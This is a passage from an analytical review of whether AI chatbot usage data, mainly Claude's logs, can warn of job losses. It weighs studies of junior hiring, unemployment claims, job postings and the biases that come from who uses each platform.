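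In Anthropic's logs, the share of employees' interactive sessions used for managing agents, such as monitoring their work, rose from 10 to 22 percent, a small sign of reorganization. A similar rise at another company might show that it was changing people's roles before it changed its hiring. But an outsider with only usage data couldn't check that interpretation against interviews and staffing records, as Anthropic's researchers could.

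The study mainly documents a change in who gets hired, rather than a loss of jobs. Anthropic tripled in size in a year and kept increasing its technical hiring, while the technical share of its staff fell from 61 to 56 percent. If these changes happened over the same period as the fall in the junior share, technical staff grew by a factor of about 2.75 (3 × 56/61) and junior technical staff by a factor of about 1.8 (2.75 × 14/21). The periods don't match exactly, but the number of juniors probably rose even as their share fell by a third. With the same change in hiring, a firm with flat sales would have ended up with fewer juniors.

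Anthropic is also unusual because it sells the AI system in question, its staff get new models early and have strong reasons to use them, and its fast growth may require more experienced people for reasons unrelated to AI. Wilmers and colleagues caution that employees' adoption of the tools is not random. Anthropic has also moved people whose tasks AI took over into other work. For example, a team that wrote short texts for the company's website began using AI for them in the spring, and its members moved on to writing and testing instructions for Claude. Usage data would have shown this automation even though no layoff followed.

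Anthropic has built an internal early-warning system to track which of its jobs are at risk. According to the study, none of the company's measures for staff directly addresses the slowdown in junior hiring, because protections for current employees don't help people the company doesn't hire.

### What heavy users expect

Anthropic's Economic Index Survey, which linked Claude users' answers to their sessions, found that people with a larger share of automated sessions, in which they handed whole tasks to AI, were more optimistic about how AI would affect their work over the next year. This was true of all six aspects of work the survey asked about, including pay, job security and the ability to find another job. If automated use were a reliable sign of coming job loss, the people who do it most might be expected to worry most.

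People who are enthusiastic about AI may simply delegate more to it. The result changed little when Anthropic adjusted for how long people had used Claude, but length of use is an imperfect measure of enthusiasm. The sample also leaves out infrequent users, and about 30 percent of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4 percent of American workers. People who have already lost their jobs may not use a chatbot regularly.

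Hartley and colleagues surveyed about 25,000 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20 percent. Among those who used AI at work, this estimate was 3.2 percentage points higher for each additional ten hours of use a week, even within the same broad occupation and demographic group.

The two results can both be true because Hartley and colleagues counted hours of use of any AI system, while Anthropic measured how much of people's Claude use was automated. Someone can spend many hours with AI and delegate little. The kind of task also matters. In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, 49 percent of the less fearful AI users used it for writing, compared with 34 percent of the more fearful. The more fearful used it more often for programming and mathematics, which are more likely to be the core of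 a person's job.

Neither survey shows what will happen to these workers. In data through 2025, Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on layoffs or job postings in more exposed occupations. Respondents to Anthropic's survey may also be better judges of other people's prospects than of their own. Over a third thought a junior colleague had more than a 60 percent chance of losing their job within a year, while only 10 percent considered losing their own job likely or very likely. If those fears are right, the optimism of a firm's heaviest users would be weak evidence about the jobs most at risk there.

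### Questions about severance, benefits and pay

Most of the uncertainty about demand and reorganization doesn't apply to questions people ask after losing a job. Someone who asks Claude to explain a severance agreement has probably received one, whatever the employer's reason for the layoff. However, the question doesn't show whether AI caused the layoff.

The best evidence that chat logs react quickly to outside events is the surge in tax questions before the US filing deadline, which Anthropic reported in the June edition of its Economic Index. Tax questions stayed at about eight times their May level through the deadline on 15 April, then dropped sharply the next day. Since usage data tracked the deadline to the day, it could in principle also track a wave of layoffs.

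Layoffs are much harder to detect than tax day, though. Most American taxpayers face the same deadline, which they know in advance, and their questions are easy to recognize. Layoffs are spread over many dates and places, and only a small part of the population goes through one in any month. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is about severance or benefits, and half of those come from people who have just lost a job. A 20 percent rise in layoffs would then increase these conversations by 10 percent. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, the count would go from 100 to 110, with a random error of about 10 on each count. In a sample of ten million, it would go from 10,000 to 11,000, with an error of about 100, so the rise would be clear. An AI company could search that many conversations, but a researcher with a small published sample would miss the change.

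Requests for help with job applications are more common than questions about severance but harder to interpret. Anthropic found that these requests fall at weekends, along with other work-related tasks, so the logs pick up job searching. An increase could come from people who have lost their jobs, from employed people who see better openings, or from applicants who send more letters because AI makes them easier to write. But in a hiring freeze, graduates who can't find work may repeatedly ask for help with applications without filing for benefits. If analysts could separate those graduates from everyone else, they could use these requests to detect a kind of displacement that unemployment claims and searches for benefits miss.

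Questions about pay are even less specific to job loss. OpenAI's *Equipping workers with insights about compensation* (2026) reports that Americans send ChatGPT nearly 3 million messages a day about wages, compensation or earnings. Of the messages OpenAI sorted by type, 26 percent asked for a pay calculation, 19 percent concerned a specific role and 18 percent concerned starting or running a business. People ask about pay when they want a raise, choose a career or set their prices, as well as when they are out of work. OpenAI also found more of these questions in industries where wages are higher and vary more, so a high number in one field may just mean that pay there is hard to look up.

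The figure does show that people ask chatbots about the labor market in very large numbers. But it is a single average, and a warning would require repeated measurements over time. Anthropic's June edition has no such series on layoffs, severance or benefits either, although its daily samples could probably support one. The closest equivalent to tax day would be a large layoff with a known date and place, such as a plant closure. If questions about severance and benefits didn't rise in that area in the days around the closure, we would have little reason to expect them to reveal smaller layoffs elsewhere.

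## What usage measures have shown when set against jobs data

Several research teams have compared measures of AI use with records of unemployment, hiring, employment and pay. Most of them rank occupations by how much of their work appears in Claude's logs, then check whether the highly ranked occupations have done worse than others since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. So far, unemployment has not risen faster in the highly ranked occupations. Employers seem to have hired fewer people in their early twenties for these occupations, though researchers disagree about how much of that is due to AI.

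### Unemployment and hiring in the household survey

Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic matched their observed exposure scores to the Current Population Survey, which asks unemployed people about their last job. They compared the quarter of workers with the highest exposure to the 30 percent whose occupations scored zero. Even before ChatGPT, the exposed workers earned 47 percent more on average, and 17.4 percent had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed.

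To allow for such differences, Massenkoff and McCrory looked only at how the gap in unemployment changed, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change among exposed workers) − (change among unexposed workers)

If unemployment rose from 3.0 to 3.4 percent in the exposed group and from 5.0 to 5.3 percent in the unexposed group, the estimated effect of AI would be 0.4 − 0.3, or 0.1 percentage points. The method assumes that the two groups' unemployment rates would have moved in parallel without AI. They didn't during the pandemic, when unemployment rose much more among unexposed workers, who are more likely to work in person.

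The estimate showed a slight relative increase in unemployment among exposed workers, but it was too small to distinguish from zero. The data could have revealed a difference of about 1 percentage point. McCrory updated the analysis in July 2026 and again found no relative increase, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar* (2026).

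Unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations was flat too. But that figure misses people looking for a first job, who have no previous occupation for the survey to record, and people who have given up looking, who don't count as unemployed. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore used the survey's repeated interviews to measure the share of people aged 22 to 25 who started a new job each month. The share starting one in an unexposed occupation stayed at about 2 percent a month. The share starting one in a highly exposed occupation fell by about half a percentage point, with the two series separating in 2024. The job-finding rate in exposed occupations, averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, was 14 percent lower than in 2022, a difference that is barely statistically significant. People over 25 showed no such fall.

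The young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found other work or gone back to school, and surveys often misrecord job changes. The result also deserves less weight because it only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance and is one of several that the researchers examined, which covered unemployment and hiring at different ages.

### Agreement with a government projection

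BLS projects employment in each occupation ten years ahead. Massenkoff and McCrory found that for every 10 percentage points of observed exposure, projected growth from 2024 to 2034 was 0.6 points lower. At that rate, an occupation with 75 percent exposure, such as computer programming, would grow 4.5 points less over the decade than one with none, or less than half a point a year. The theoretical score β was not related to the projections in this way. Massenkoff and McCrory regard this as some validation of their measure but call the relationship slight.

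Agreement between the exposure score and BLS projections does not validate the score against outcomes, because the projections are only what BLS analysts expected in 2025. If an occupation looks vulnerable on both, the score and the projection may both be right or may share the same mistake.

Exposure and projected growth could also be correlated for a reason unrelated to AI's effect on jobs. If some occupations have been shrinking for years because their work is routine, analysts would probably project further decline, and people might find the same routine tasks easy to hand to Claude. The correlation would then appear even if AI never caused anyone in those occupations to lose a job.

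BLS's forecasting record makes the agreement even less reassuring. Massenkoff and McCrory note that its past occupational projections got the direction right but added little predictive value beyond extending earlier trends in a straight line. They also cite a prominent attempt to identify jobs that could move offshore, which classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs had grown at a healthy rate.

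### Young workers on ADP's payrolls

A much larger effect appears in payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used ADP's records of firms that appeared every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by β, from least to most exposed.

Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group, so there was no general loss of exposed jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), which is the study's headline figure.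 Only about half of that shortfall is an actual fall in employment, and the rest is growth in the other groups. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The shortfall came from reduced hiring. Young workers left their jobs at a lower rate after 2022, and that rate fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as elsewhere. Unemployment claims and unemployment rates by occupation mostly miss people who never get a first job, so the payroll results and the flat unemployment figures can both be right.

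Brynjolfsson and colleagues have changed their headline figure since they first circulated the study in August 2025. That version gave a relative decline of 13 percent and a later one gave 16 percent, both from regressions that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. The 2026 version leads with the simpler comparison, which needs no model. By that measure, the shortfall grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent eleven months later.

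The firm-adjusted estimates were sensitive to how the researchers processed the data. For the 2026 version, they added newer months, improved the matching of job titles to occupations and filled in missing occupation codes from workers' histories. With the original sample rules, the estimated decline for the most exposed group is now about 5 percent and not statistically significant, compared with about 11 percent in the first version. The estimated decline for the second most exposed group changed little, from 10 percent to about 12 percent.

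### What Claude's logs add

The 19 percent figure does not depend on usage data, because β is a judgment about what AI could do. Claude's logs enter in a separate test of whether the type of AI use matters. For each age group, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated

ΔE = a + b1·A + b2·G + b3·U + e

where ΔE is the percentage change in an occupation's employment from November 2022 to June 2026. A measures how much of the Claude use for its tasks is automation, G how much is augmentation, and U the overall amount of use. Each is in standard deviations, so b1 is the difference in employment growth between two occupations that are one standard deviation apart in automation but alike in the other two measures.

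The table gives the results in percentage points, based on the March 2025 release of the Anthropic Economic Index. An asterisk marks estimates significant at the 5 percent level.

| Age | Automation | Augmentation | Overall use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8\* | +1.6 | −2.9 |
| 26–30 | −3.6\* | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 | −1.7 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 | −2.3 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4\* | −2.0 |
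| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 | −3.7\* |

For the youngest workers, the amount of Claude use had no clear relation to employment once the regression included the type of use. Automation had a strong negative relation, which weakened steadily with age. The estimate for the youngest group was −8.4 when three later releases of the Index were combined, so the result doesn't depend on one batch of conversations. If it holds, the automation share would be a more useful sign of displacement than the volume of requests.

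The dates limit what this result can show about early warning, because the March 2025 release came out 28 months into the 43 months over which the regression measures employment. Use in early 2025 can't have been an early sign of a hiring slowdown that was well under way by then. The slowdown could also have caused some of the use, if firms that had stopped hiring juniors gave the juniors' tasks to Claude.

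Brynjolfsson and colleagues also grouped states by Claude use relative to the size of the labor force. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states with the most use, and it fell least in the states with the least use. This pattern is consistent with displacement, but states with many technology companies might also tend to have both heavy use and weak junior hiring. Because ADP's data don't identify firms, the researchers couldn't check whether the firms that adopted AI were the ones that hired fewer young people.

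### Other explanations for the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not causal. The main objection to a causal interpretation is timing. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, points out that hiring in exposed occupations began to weaken in 2022, when AI models could do very little. Two other papers date the start of the decline to between March 2022, when the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates, and the release of ChatGPT.

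Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, so part of the later decline was a return to normal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. They attribute 13 points of that fall to the end of the boom, while the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level. They add that a simple return to normal should have ended in late 2022, but the decline continued for more than three years.

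In one study, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 points relative to the least exposed fifth. That estimate comes from a regression without controls. The study also ran the regression with controls to test other explanations for the fall.

| Control added | Estimate for ages 22–25 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | Yes |
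| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | Yes |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | Yes |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points | Only at the 10 percent level |
| All three | −8.0 points | No |

Controlling for interest rates makes almost no difference, but this may be a poor test because the control uses rate changes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, while exposed occupations are mainly office work. The gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked, which is better evidence against them as the cause. Hiring cuts in the technology industry don't explain the gap either, since leaving out technology firms or computer occupations hardly changes the result.

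Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job postings, found that the link between AI exposure and weaker junior hiring largely disappeared once they accounted for remote work. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same regression on ADP's records, the link with AI became stronger and the link with remote work disappeared. One possible reason for the difference is that Lambert and Schindler identified junior workers by role, while the ADP study used age.

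Education is the hardest explanation to rule out. Graduates who studied through the pandemic may have learned less, and the jobs most exposed to AI employ many graduates. Controlling for education halves the estimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may affect graduates more because language models are good at what people learn from textbooks, in which case the control would remove part of AI's real effect. They also find a similar divergence among occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, which worse schooling for graduates can't easily explain. But no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35 percent graduates, so there are few comparisons between jobs that differ in exposure but not in education.

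The ADP sample may also exaggerate the gap. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13.2 points relative to the least exposed in ADP's records, but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau. The margin of error for the survey estimate includes zero. In professional services, information and finance, the two sources nearly agree, with relative declines of 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing much faster. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey accounts for part of the difference. Some young people may also have found work at small new firms, which are rare among ADP's clients. The evidence for a decline is therefore much stronger for office jobs in business services than for the whole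 economy.

### Unemployment claims in California

The Labor Department's weekly claims totals don't include occupations, but people who file in California choose their previous job from a list. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) used these responses to build a monthly tracker with the state's Employment Development Department, described in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*. They sorted claims into high, moderate and low exposure, once by β and once by how often people use Claude for the occupation's tasks.

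Neither version shows a statewide rise in claims from exposed occupations through May 2026. By the β measure, the highly exposed group's share of claims rose from 27.8 percent in 2017–2019 to 30.3 percent in 2023–2025, but Hyman and colleagues found no statistically significant increase over the pre-pandemic period.

Claims did rise among some smaller groups. Claims from college-educated workers in highly exposed occupations rose after ChatGPT's release and were still elevated in May 2026, while claims from workers with low exposure showed no noticeable change in trend. Highly exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area also filed more claims, as did those in the information and professional services sectors. Technology companies had hired heavily in that region and those sectors during the pandemic and then cut back. Hyman and colleagues say it is hard to find explanations other than AI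 for increases that last into 2025 and 2026, but don't claim that AI caused them.

California's AI job tracker was also tested on layoffs that employers had blamed on AI. According to TechInformed's *California launches AI job tracker finds no statewide layoff surge*, the test covered six large employers that announced such layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025. It used the planned layoff dates from the notices that employers must file before mass layoffs. Unemployment claims rose after those dates, and about 58 percent of the affected employees filed within ten weeks. The tracker can therefore detect a large layoff, but the test relied on the employers' own statements that AI was the reason.

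Like other claims data, the tracker would miss most of a hiring freeze. Its charts leave out people aged 25 and under because there are too few of them for reliable figures, according to California EDD's *AI and the Labor Market*. ADP's records show a decline in almost exactly that age group. Claimants also report their own occupations, and the counts can change in later updates as the department processes late claims.

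The tracker is timely because claims data are available quickly. The June 2026 report already included claims filed up to 30 May. The Claude measure it used dates from February 2025, and Hyman and colleagues found that replacing it with the observed exposure scores of March 2026 didn't change the results. They used Claude data to decide which claims to group together, not to measure when claims rose or fell.

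### Job postings, wages and two reviews

Job postings should respond to a hiring freeze sooner than employment does. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor-Market Effects of AI?* (2026), published in Liberty Street Economics by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, combines Anthropic's exposure measure with job postings that Lightcast collected from 2018 to 2025. For each quarter, it compares postings in occupations with an exposure score of at least 0.2 to postings in all other occupations.

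Job postings for the exposed occupations fell relative to the others, but the decline began before 2022, did not speed up after ChatGPT's release and leveled off after 2023. Within the exposed occupations, postings for junior and senior roles moved roughly in parallel. Liberty Street Economics concludes that AI may be contributing to the slowdown in hiring but isn't the main cause.

This conflicts with the payroll study, in which the gap kept growing until 2026 and affected only young workers. The two may measure different things. Lightcast classifies a posting as junior from its text, and an employer can advertise a junior role and give it to a 30-year-old. Postings also show what employers say they plan to do, not whom they hire. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that AI leads employers to post more vacancies they have less intention of filling, which would hide a fall in hiring.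 The ADP records count people on payrolls, so they are better evidence about who got the jobs, but the Lightcast data cover many more employers.

Hartley and colleagues consistently estimated fewer job postings and more moves out of work in exposed occupations, but none of these effects was statistically significant.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, by Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, estimates that real wages in occupations with observed exposure of at least 0.5 fell by 6.7 percent relative to other occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok could match only 321 of about 800 occupations. Their wage data come from the slow-moving OEWS survey, and five of the six panels behind its May 2023 estimates predate ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who observed individual workers' base pay, found that it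 differed little by exposure.

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) review this literature in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, and describe AI's effects on the labor market so far as "small and somewhat mixed". They see some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, and think most of the transition is still to come. Brookings' review, *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, goes further and calls claims of harm to particular groups of workers premature.

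### Online discussion as a leading indicator

The closest thing to a test of lead time measures discussion of AI instead of its use. Cao, Hua and colleagues (2025) report in *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?* that discussion of language models on Reddit and in the news predicts changes in employment one to seven months ahead. They started from posts and articles describing uses of language models, each labeled with the users' occupations. Their outcomes were Indeed's job postings index and three measures built from about 4 million LinkedIn profiles: net movement into an occupation, time spent in a job and time between jobs.

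They first ran Granger causality tests, which check whether the past of one series helps predict another beyond what that series' own past can predict:

y(t) = a + b1·y(t−1) + … + bp·y(t−p) + c1·x(t−1) + … + cp·x(t−p) + e(t)

Here y is the employment measure, x is the amount of discussion and p is the number of months the equation looks back. If all the c coefficients are zero, discussion adds nothing to the prediction of y. A significant result doesn't show that discussion causes anything, despite the test's name. It also doesn't show whether more discussion precedes fewer jobs or more jobs, so it can't by itself warn of job loss.

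The main analysis covers the 25 months from June 2022 to June 2024. With p set to 7, the equation has 15 coefficients to estimate from 25 monthly data points. Cao and colleagues also ran many tests, since 13 groups of occupations, four outcomes, two sources of discussion and seven lags make 728 combinations. If discussion had no predictive value, about 36 would still pass the usual 5 percent threshold, or about 7 at the stricter 1 percent level used in some of the results. The paper describes no correction for this.

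The lags form no clear pattern. Reddit discussion appears to lead job postings by one month in healthcare, five in computer occupations and seven in the arts. For education, the paper gives a lead of about seven months in one passage and one month in another. Someone watching Reddit for a warning about a particular occupation wouldn't know when to expect postings to change.

Cao and colleagues tested their forecasts out of sample, which most studies of AI and jobs do not do. They forecast one and three months ahead, with and without the Reddit discussion data, each time fitting their models to only the latest ten months. Adding the discussion data improved one-month forecasts of job postings in eight of the 13 occupation groups, far more than chance alone would produce if the groups were independent.

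They aren't independent, though. Postings fell in all occupations after mid-2022, while discussion of AI was growing. Almost any series that rose steadily over those two years might have improved a forecast based on ten months of past postings. The test also allows at most 15 one-month forecasts for each series, from a single period of falling demand. A comparison with an unrelated rising series would have shown whether the content of the discussion mattered.

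### Forecasts of official figures

None of these studies forecast an official figure before its publication. Cao and colleagues came closest, but they made their forecasts after the fact and were predicting private data from Indeed and LinkedIn. The other studies used AI data to sort occupations and then looked back at what had happened to them. The table compares the date of each Claude-based measure with the period the jobs data cover.

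| Study | Claude measure published | Jobs data | Result for exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massenkoff and McCrory | March 2026 | Household survey, from 2016 | No significant rise in unemployment, 14% lower job finding at ages 22–25 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | March 2025 | ADP payrolls, November 2022 to June 2026 | Lower employment at ages 22–25 where use is mostly automation |
| Hyman and colleagues | February 2025 | California claims, January 2019 to May 2026 | No statewide rise, increases in some groups |
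| Liberty Street Economics | March 2026 | Lightcast postings, 2018 to 2025 | A decline that began before ChatGPT |
| Edlich and Slok | March 2026 | OEWS wages and employment, 2015 to 2025 | Lower wages, no effect on employment |

In every study, most of the period studied had passed before the usage measure existed. The studies also gave each occupation a fixed score, so none tested whether a rise in an occupation's AI use came before a fall in its employment.

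The gap that the payroll study reported in August 2025 kept widening, so the study has passed an informal test. But that gap was based on β, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they make no predictions. In July 2026, McCrory predicted that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment over the following year. This was a judgment informed by Anthropic's research, not a model's output, and it included no number to check. OpenAI's AI Jobs Transition Framework is also a forecast, and it can't be checked until employment figures for the years ahead come out.

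## How the platform's user base distorts the measure

An occupation's exposure score built from Claude's logs depends on who uses Claude and how much, as well as on the work itself. Most studies that compared AI use with jobs data gave each occupation a fixed score, as if it depended only on the work. To test how much this matters, Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, ran the same regression with ten different scores. The results varied widely, though the user base is only one of several possible reasons.

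### Shares of conversations and shares of jobs

The *representation ratio* ψ compares an occupation's presence on a platform with its size:

ψ = share of conversations / share of employment

A ratio of 1 means the occupation's share of conversations matches its share of jobs. The ratios in the table are calculated from Yin and Ogut's figures for US employment in May 2024 and Claude use in February 2026.

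| Occupation group | Employment | Claude.ai conversations | Ratio | API use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% | 9.5 | 51.7% | 15.2 |
| Education and library | 5.8% | 13.5% | 2.3 | 3.1% | 0.5 |
| Office and administrative support | 11.8% | 9.4% | 0.8 | 17.6% | 1.5 |
| Management | 7.1% | 4.3% | 0.6 | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
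| Transportation and material moving | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.02 | 0.2% | 0.02 |

On Claude.ai, the ratio for computer occupations is about 120 times the ratio for food preparation. Yin and Ogut report a smaller spread, with the highest group's ratio 72 times the lowest. Different dates don't explain this, because the conversation shares for both groups come from February 2026. The figure of 72 probably comes from an appendix table that lists ratios of 9.41 for computer occupations and 0.13 for transportation. But the table's lowest ratio is 0.06, for building and grounds cleaning, which would make the spread about 157. With the February shares for transportation, the spread would be more than 300.

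Yin and Ogut interpret ψ as a measure of who uses the platform, but the logs usually don't record users' jobs. Managers have a ψ of 0.6, which suggests they are underrepresented on Claude.ai, yet their share of respondents to Anthropic's survey of Claude users was more than three times their share of employment. The respondents may not be typical of all users, but managers could easily be overrepresented despite their low ψ.

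The ratio also reflects real differences in how useful AI is to each occupation. Even if a platform's users were representative of the workforce, programmers would probably have more conversations than cooks, because AI can help with more of a programmer's work.

If Claude's share of an occupation's AI use stayed constant, it would do little harm to an early warning that follows that occupation over time. For example, if Claude always handled a tenth of the AI use in bookkeeping, a 20 percent rise in that use would still appear as a 20 percent rise in Claude conversations. The share causes more trouble when it changes, or when researchers compare occupations, as nearly all existing studies do.

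### The bias formula

Let E be an occupation's true exposure and β the effect of exposure on employment. Researchers can't observe E, so they use a platform's score P instead:

P = λE + v

Here λ is the amount by which the score rises when true exposure rises by one unit, and v is everything else that affects the score. A platform that overrepresents highly exposed occupations tends to have a λ above 1. The ratio κ is the variance of true exposure divided by the variance of v, so a higher κ means a less noisy score. With enough data, a regression that uses P instead of E gives

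βλκ / (λ²κ + 1)

Suppose κ is 4. If λ is 1, the regression recovers 4/5, or 0.80, of the true effect, because random noise weakens the estimate as it does with Google Trends data. If λ is 3, the regression recovers only 12/37, or 0.32, because the platform has stretched the differences between occupations. A λ below 1 can make the estimate too large. If κ is 16 and λ is 0.5, the estimate is 1.6 times the true effect.

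More conversations from the same kinds of users don't solve the problem. If 32 percent of a platform's conversations are about computer work, a random sample of a million will give an estimate within about 0.1 percentage points of that share, and a sample of a hundred million within about 0.01. Both estimates will still be far from the 3.4 percent of workers who have computer jobs. In the formula, a larger sample reduces the random part of v, which raises κ, but it doesn't change λ. With λ at 3, raising κ from 4 to 400 increases the share of the effect recovered only from 0.32 to 0.33.

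The formula applies to scores in their original units, but Yin and Ogut rescaled every score in their regressions to have a standard deviation of 1. Rescaling removes the stretching caused by λ, so stretching alone can't explain differences between the rescaled estimates. Each estimate equals the true effect of one standard deviation of exposure, multiplied by the correlation between the score and true exposure. When κ is 4, that correlation is 0.89 if λ is 1 and 0.99 if λ is 3, so after rescaling the more skewed platform gives the better estimate. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the estimate can't be larger than the true effect unless the score also reflects something other than exposure.

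### Ten scores in one regression

Yin and Ogut used the American Community Survey for 2015 to 2024, with 13.1 million person-years (one person's answers in one year) from wage and salary workers aged 16 to 64. In simplified form, their regression is

y = α(o) + γ(s) + δ(t) + β·P(o)·Post(t) + controls + e

The outcome y is 1 if the person has a job and 0 if not. The terms α, γ and δ control for fixed differences between occupations, states and years. Post is 1 in 2023 and 2024 and 0 before. The coefficient β measures how employment changed after 2022 in high-scoring occupations relative to low-scoring ones.

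Three of the ten scores are the observed exposure measure that Massenkoff and McCrory published and two modified versions of it. Five are each occupation's share of use in Claude.ai or the API at different dates. The last two come from the Microsoft Copilot study. The table gives the change in employment, in percentage points, for a one-standard-deviation higher score. An asterisk marks estimates significant at the 5 percent level.

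| Score | All years | Without 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed exposure, as published | −0.139\* | −0.003 |
| Observed exposure, reweighted | −0.010 | −0.020 |
| Observed exposure with February 2026 usage | −0.155\* | −0.001 |
| Claude.ai share, December 2024 | −0.116\* | −0.017 |
| Claude.ai share, August 2025 | −0.163\* | −0.072 |
| Claude.ai share, February 2026 | −0.222\* | −0.162\* |
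| API share, August 2025 | −0.144\* | −0.062 |
| API share, February 2026 | −0.152\* | −0.061 |
| Copilot score | −0.191\* | −0.161\* |
| Copilot score, reweighted | −0.110\* | −0.036 |

Yin and Ogut report that the estimates differ by a factor of 1.9, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest of the eight scores they didn't reweight (0.222 / 0.116). Across all ten scores, the ratio is about 22.

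The three Claude.ai shares are the clearest evidence that occupations' exposure scores aren't fixed. The estimated loss of employment is nearly twice as large with the February 2026 scores as with the December 2024 scores, although the jobs data end in 2024 in both cases. Over those 14 months, 42 percent of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking, even though the ranking seems stable, with a correlation of 0.85.

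But the direction of this change depends on how the score is built. Yin and Ogut also used each release of the Claude data to calculate a version of observed exposure. With those scores, the estimated loss shrank from 0.113 points with the December 2024 data to 0.083 with the February 2026 data. If a changing user base were the only cause, it would have to increase the estimated loss under one kind of score and reduce it under the other.

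The regression is also a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs. Leaving out 2020 and 2021 reduces the estimate for published observed exposure from −0.139 to almost zero. Exposed jobs held up better during the pandemic, so a return to normal would look like a relative loss after 2022. Yin and Ogut write that the spread between scores barely changes without those years, but in their appendix it is more than a factor of 100. Their results also conflict on whether exposed and unexposed occupations had been on parallel paths before 2023, with none of seven scores failing the test in one passage and six of seven failing in the appendix.

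Yin and Ogut use the regression mainly to test whether the scores measure the same thing, so it doesn't have to estimate AI's true effect. If the scores do, they should give similar answers even in a flawed regression. But more than the platform input changes between regressions. Some scores don't cover every occupation in the survey, so the number of person-years varies from 8.6 million to 12.3 million. Some of the spread in results could come from comparing different sets of occupations.

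### Consumer and API data point in opposite directions

Yin and Ogut rebuilt observed exposure separately from Anthropic's Claude.ai and API data for August 2025, November 2025 and February 2026. The Claude.ai scores gave negative estimates each time (−0.087, −0.098 and −0.076), and the API scores gave positive ones (+0.015, +0.041 and +0.055). Yin and Ogut attribute the reversal to the user base, because both datasets share the same family of models and the same classifier.

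Their formula can't produce such a reversal when λ is positive, because its denominator is always positive and the estimate then has the same sign as β. A negative λ would mean that API use was lowest in the occupations with the highest true exposure, which is hard to believe when more than half of API use is for computer work.

An appendix to the study offers one possible explanation. If actual use of AI (adoption, A) affects employment separately from exposure, the estimate becomes

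(β·Cov(E,P) + ρ·Cov(A,P)) / Var(P)

where ρ is the effect of adoption and Cov stands for covariance, a measure of how closely two quantities move together. Suppose exposure reduces employment (β = −1), but workers who use AI are more likely to keep their jobs (ρ = 2). Let the covariance with exposure be 1 for both scores. If the covariance with adoption is 0.3 for the Claude.ai score, the top line is −1 + 0.6, or −0.4. If it is 0.7 for the API score, the top line is −1 + 1.4, or +0.4. The two scores could then give opposite signs without either being wrong about exposure.

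A company's customer service program can send thousands of API requests without a worker typing anything, so those requests have no individual user whose occupation could be over- or underrepresented. The API is also used for different work than Claude.ai. Education makes up 13.5 percent of Claude.ai use but 3.1 percent of API use, while office and administrative work makes up 9.4 percent of Claude.ai use and 17.6 percent of API use. API use is also more often fully automated, which may affect jobs differently.

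Chance may account for much of the reversal. None of the three API estimates differs significantly from zero, and only one of the Claude.ai estimates does at the 5 percent level. Without 2020 and 2021, the Claude.ai estimates all become positive, and the API estimates for August and November become negative. When Yin and Ogut used simple shares of use instead of rebuilt exposure scores, the estimates were negative for both Claude.ai and the API. The regressions also cover different numbers of people, 5.8 million for Claude.ai and 4.5 million for the API in February 2026. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the user base alone can reverse a result.

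### Reweighting and what it removes

Yin and Ogut's proposed correction is to divide each occupation's score by its representation ratio:

reweighted score = P / ψ

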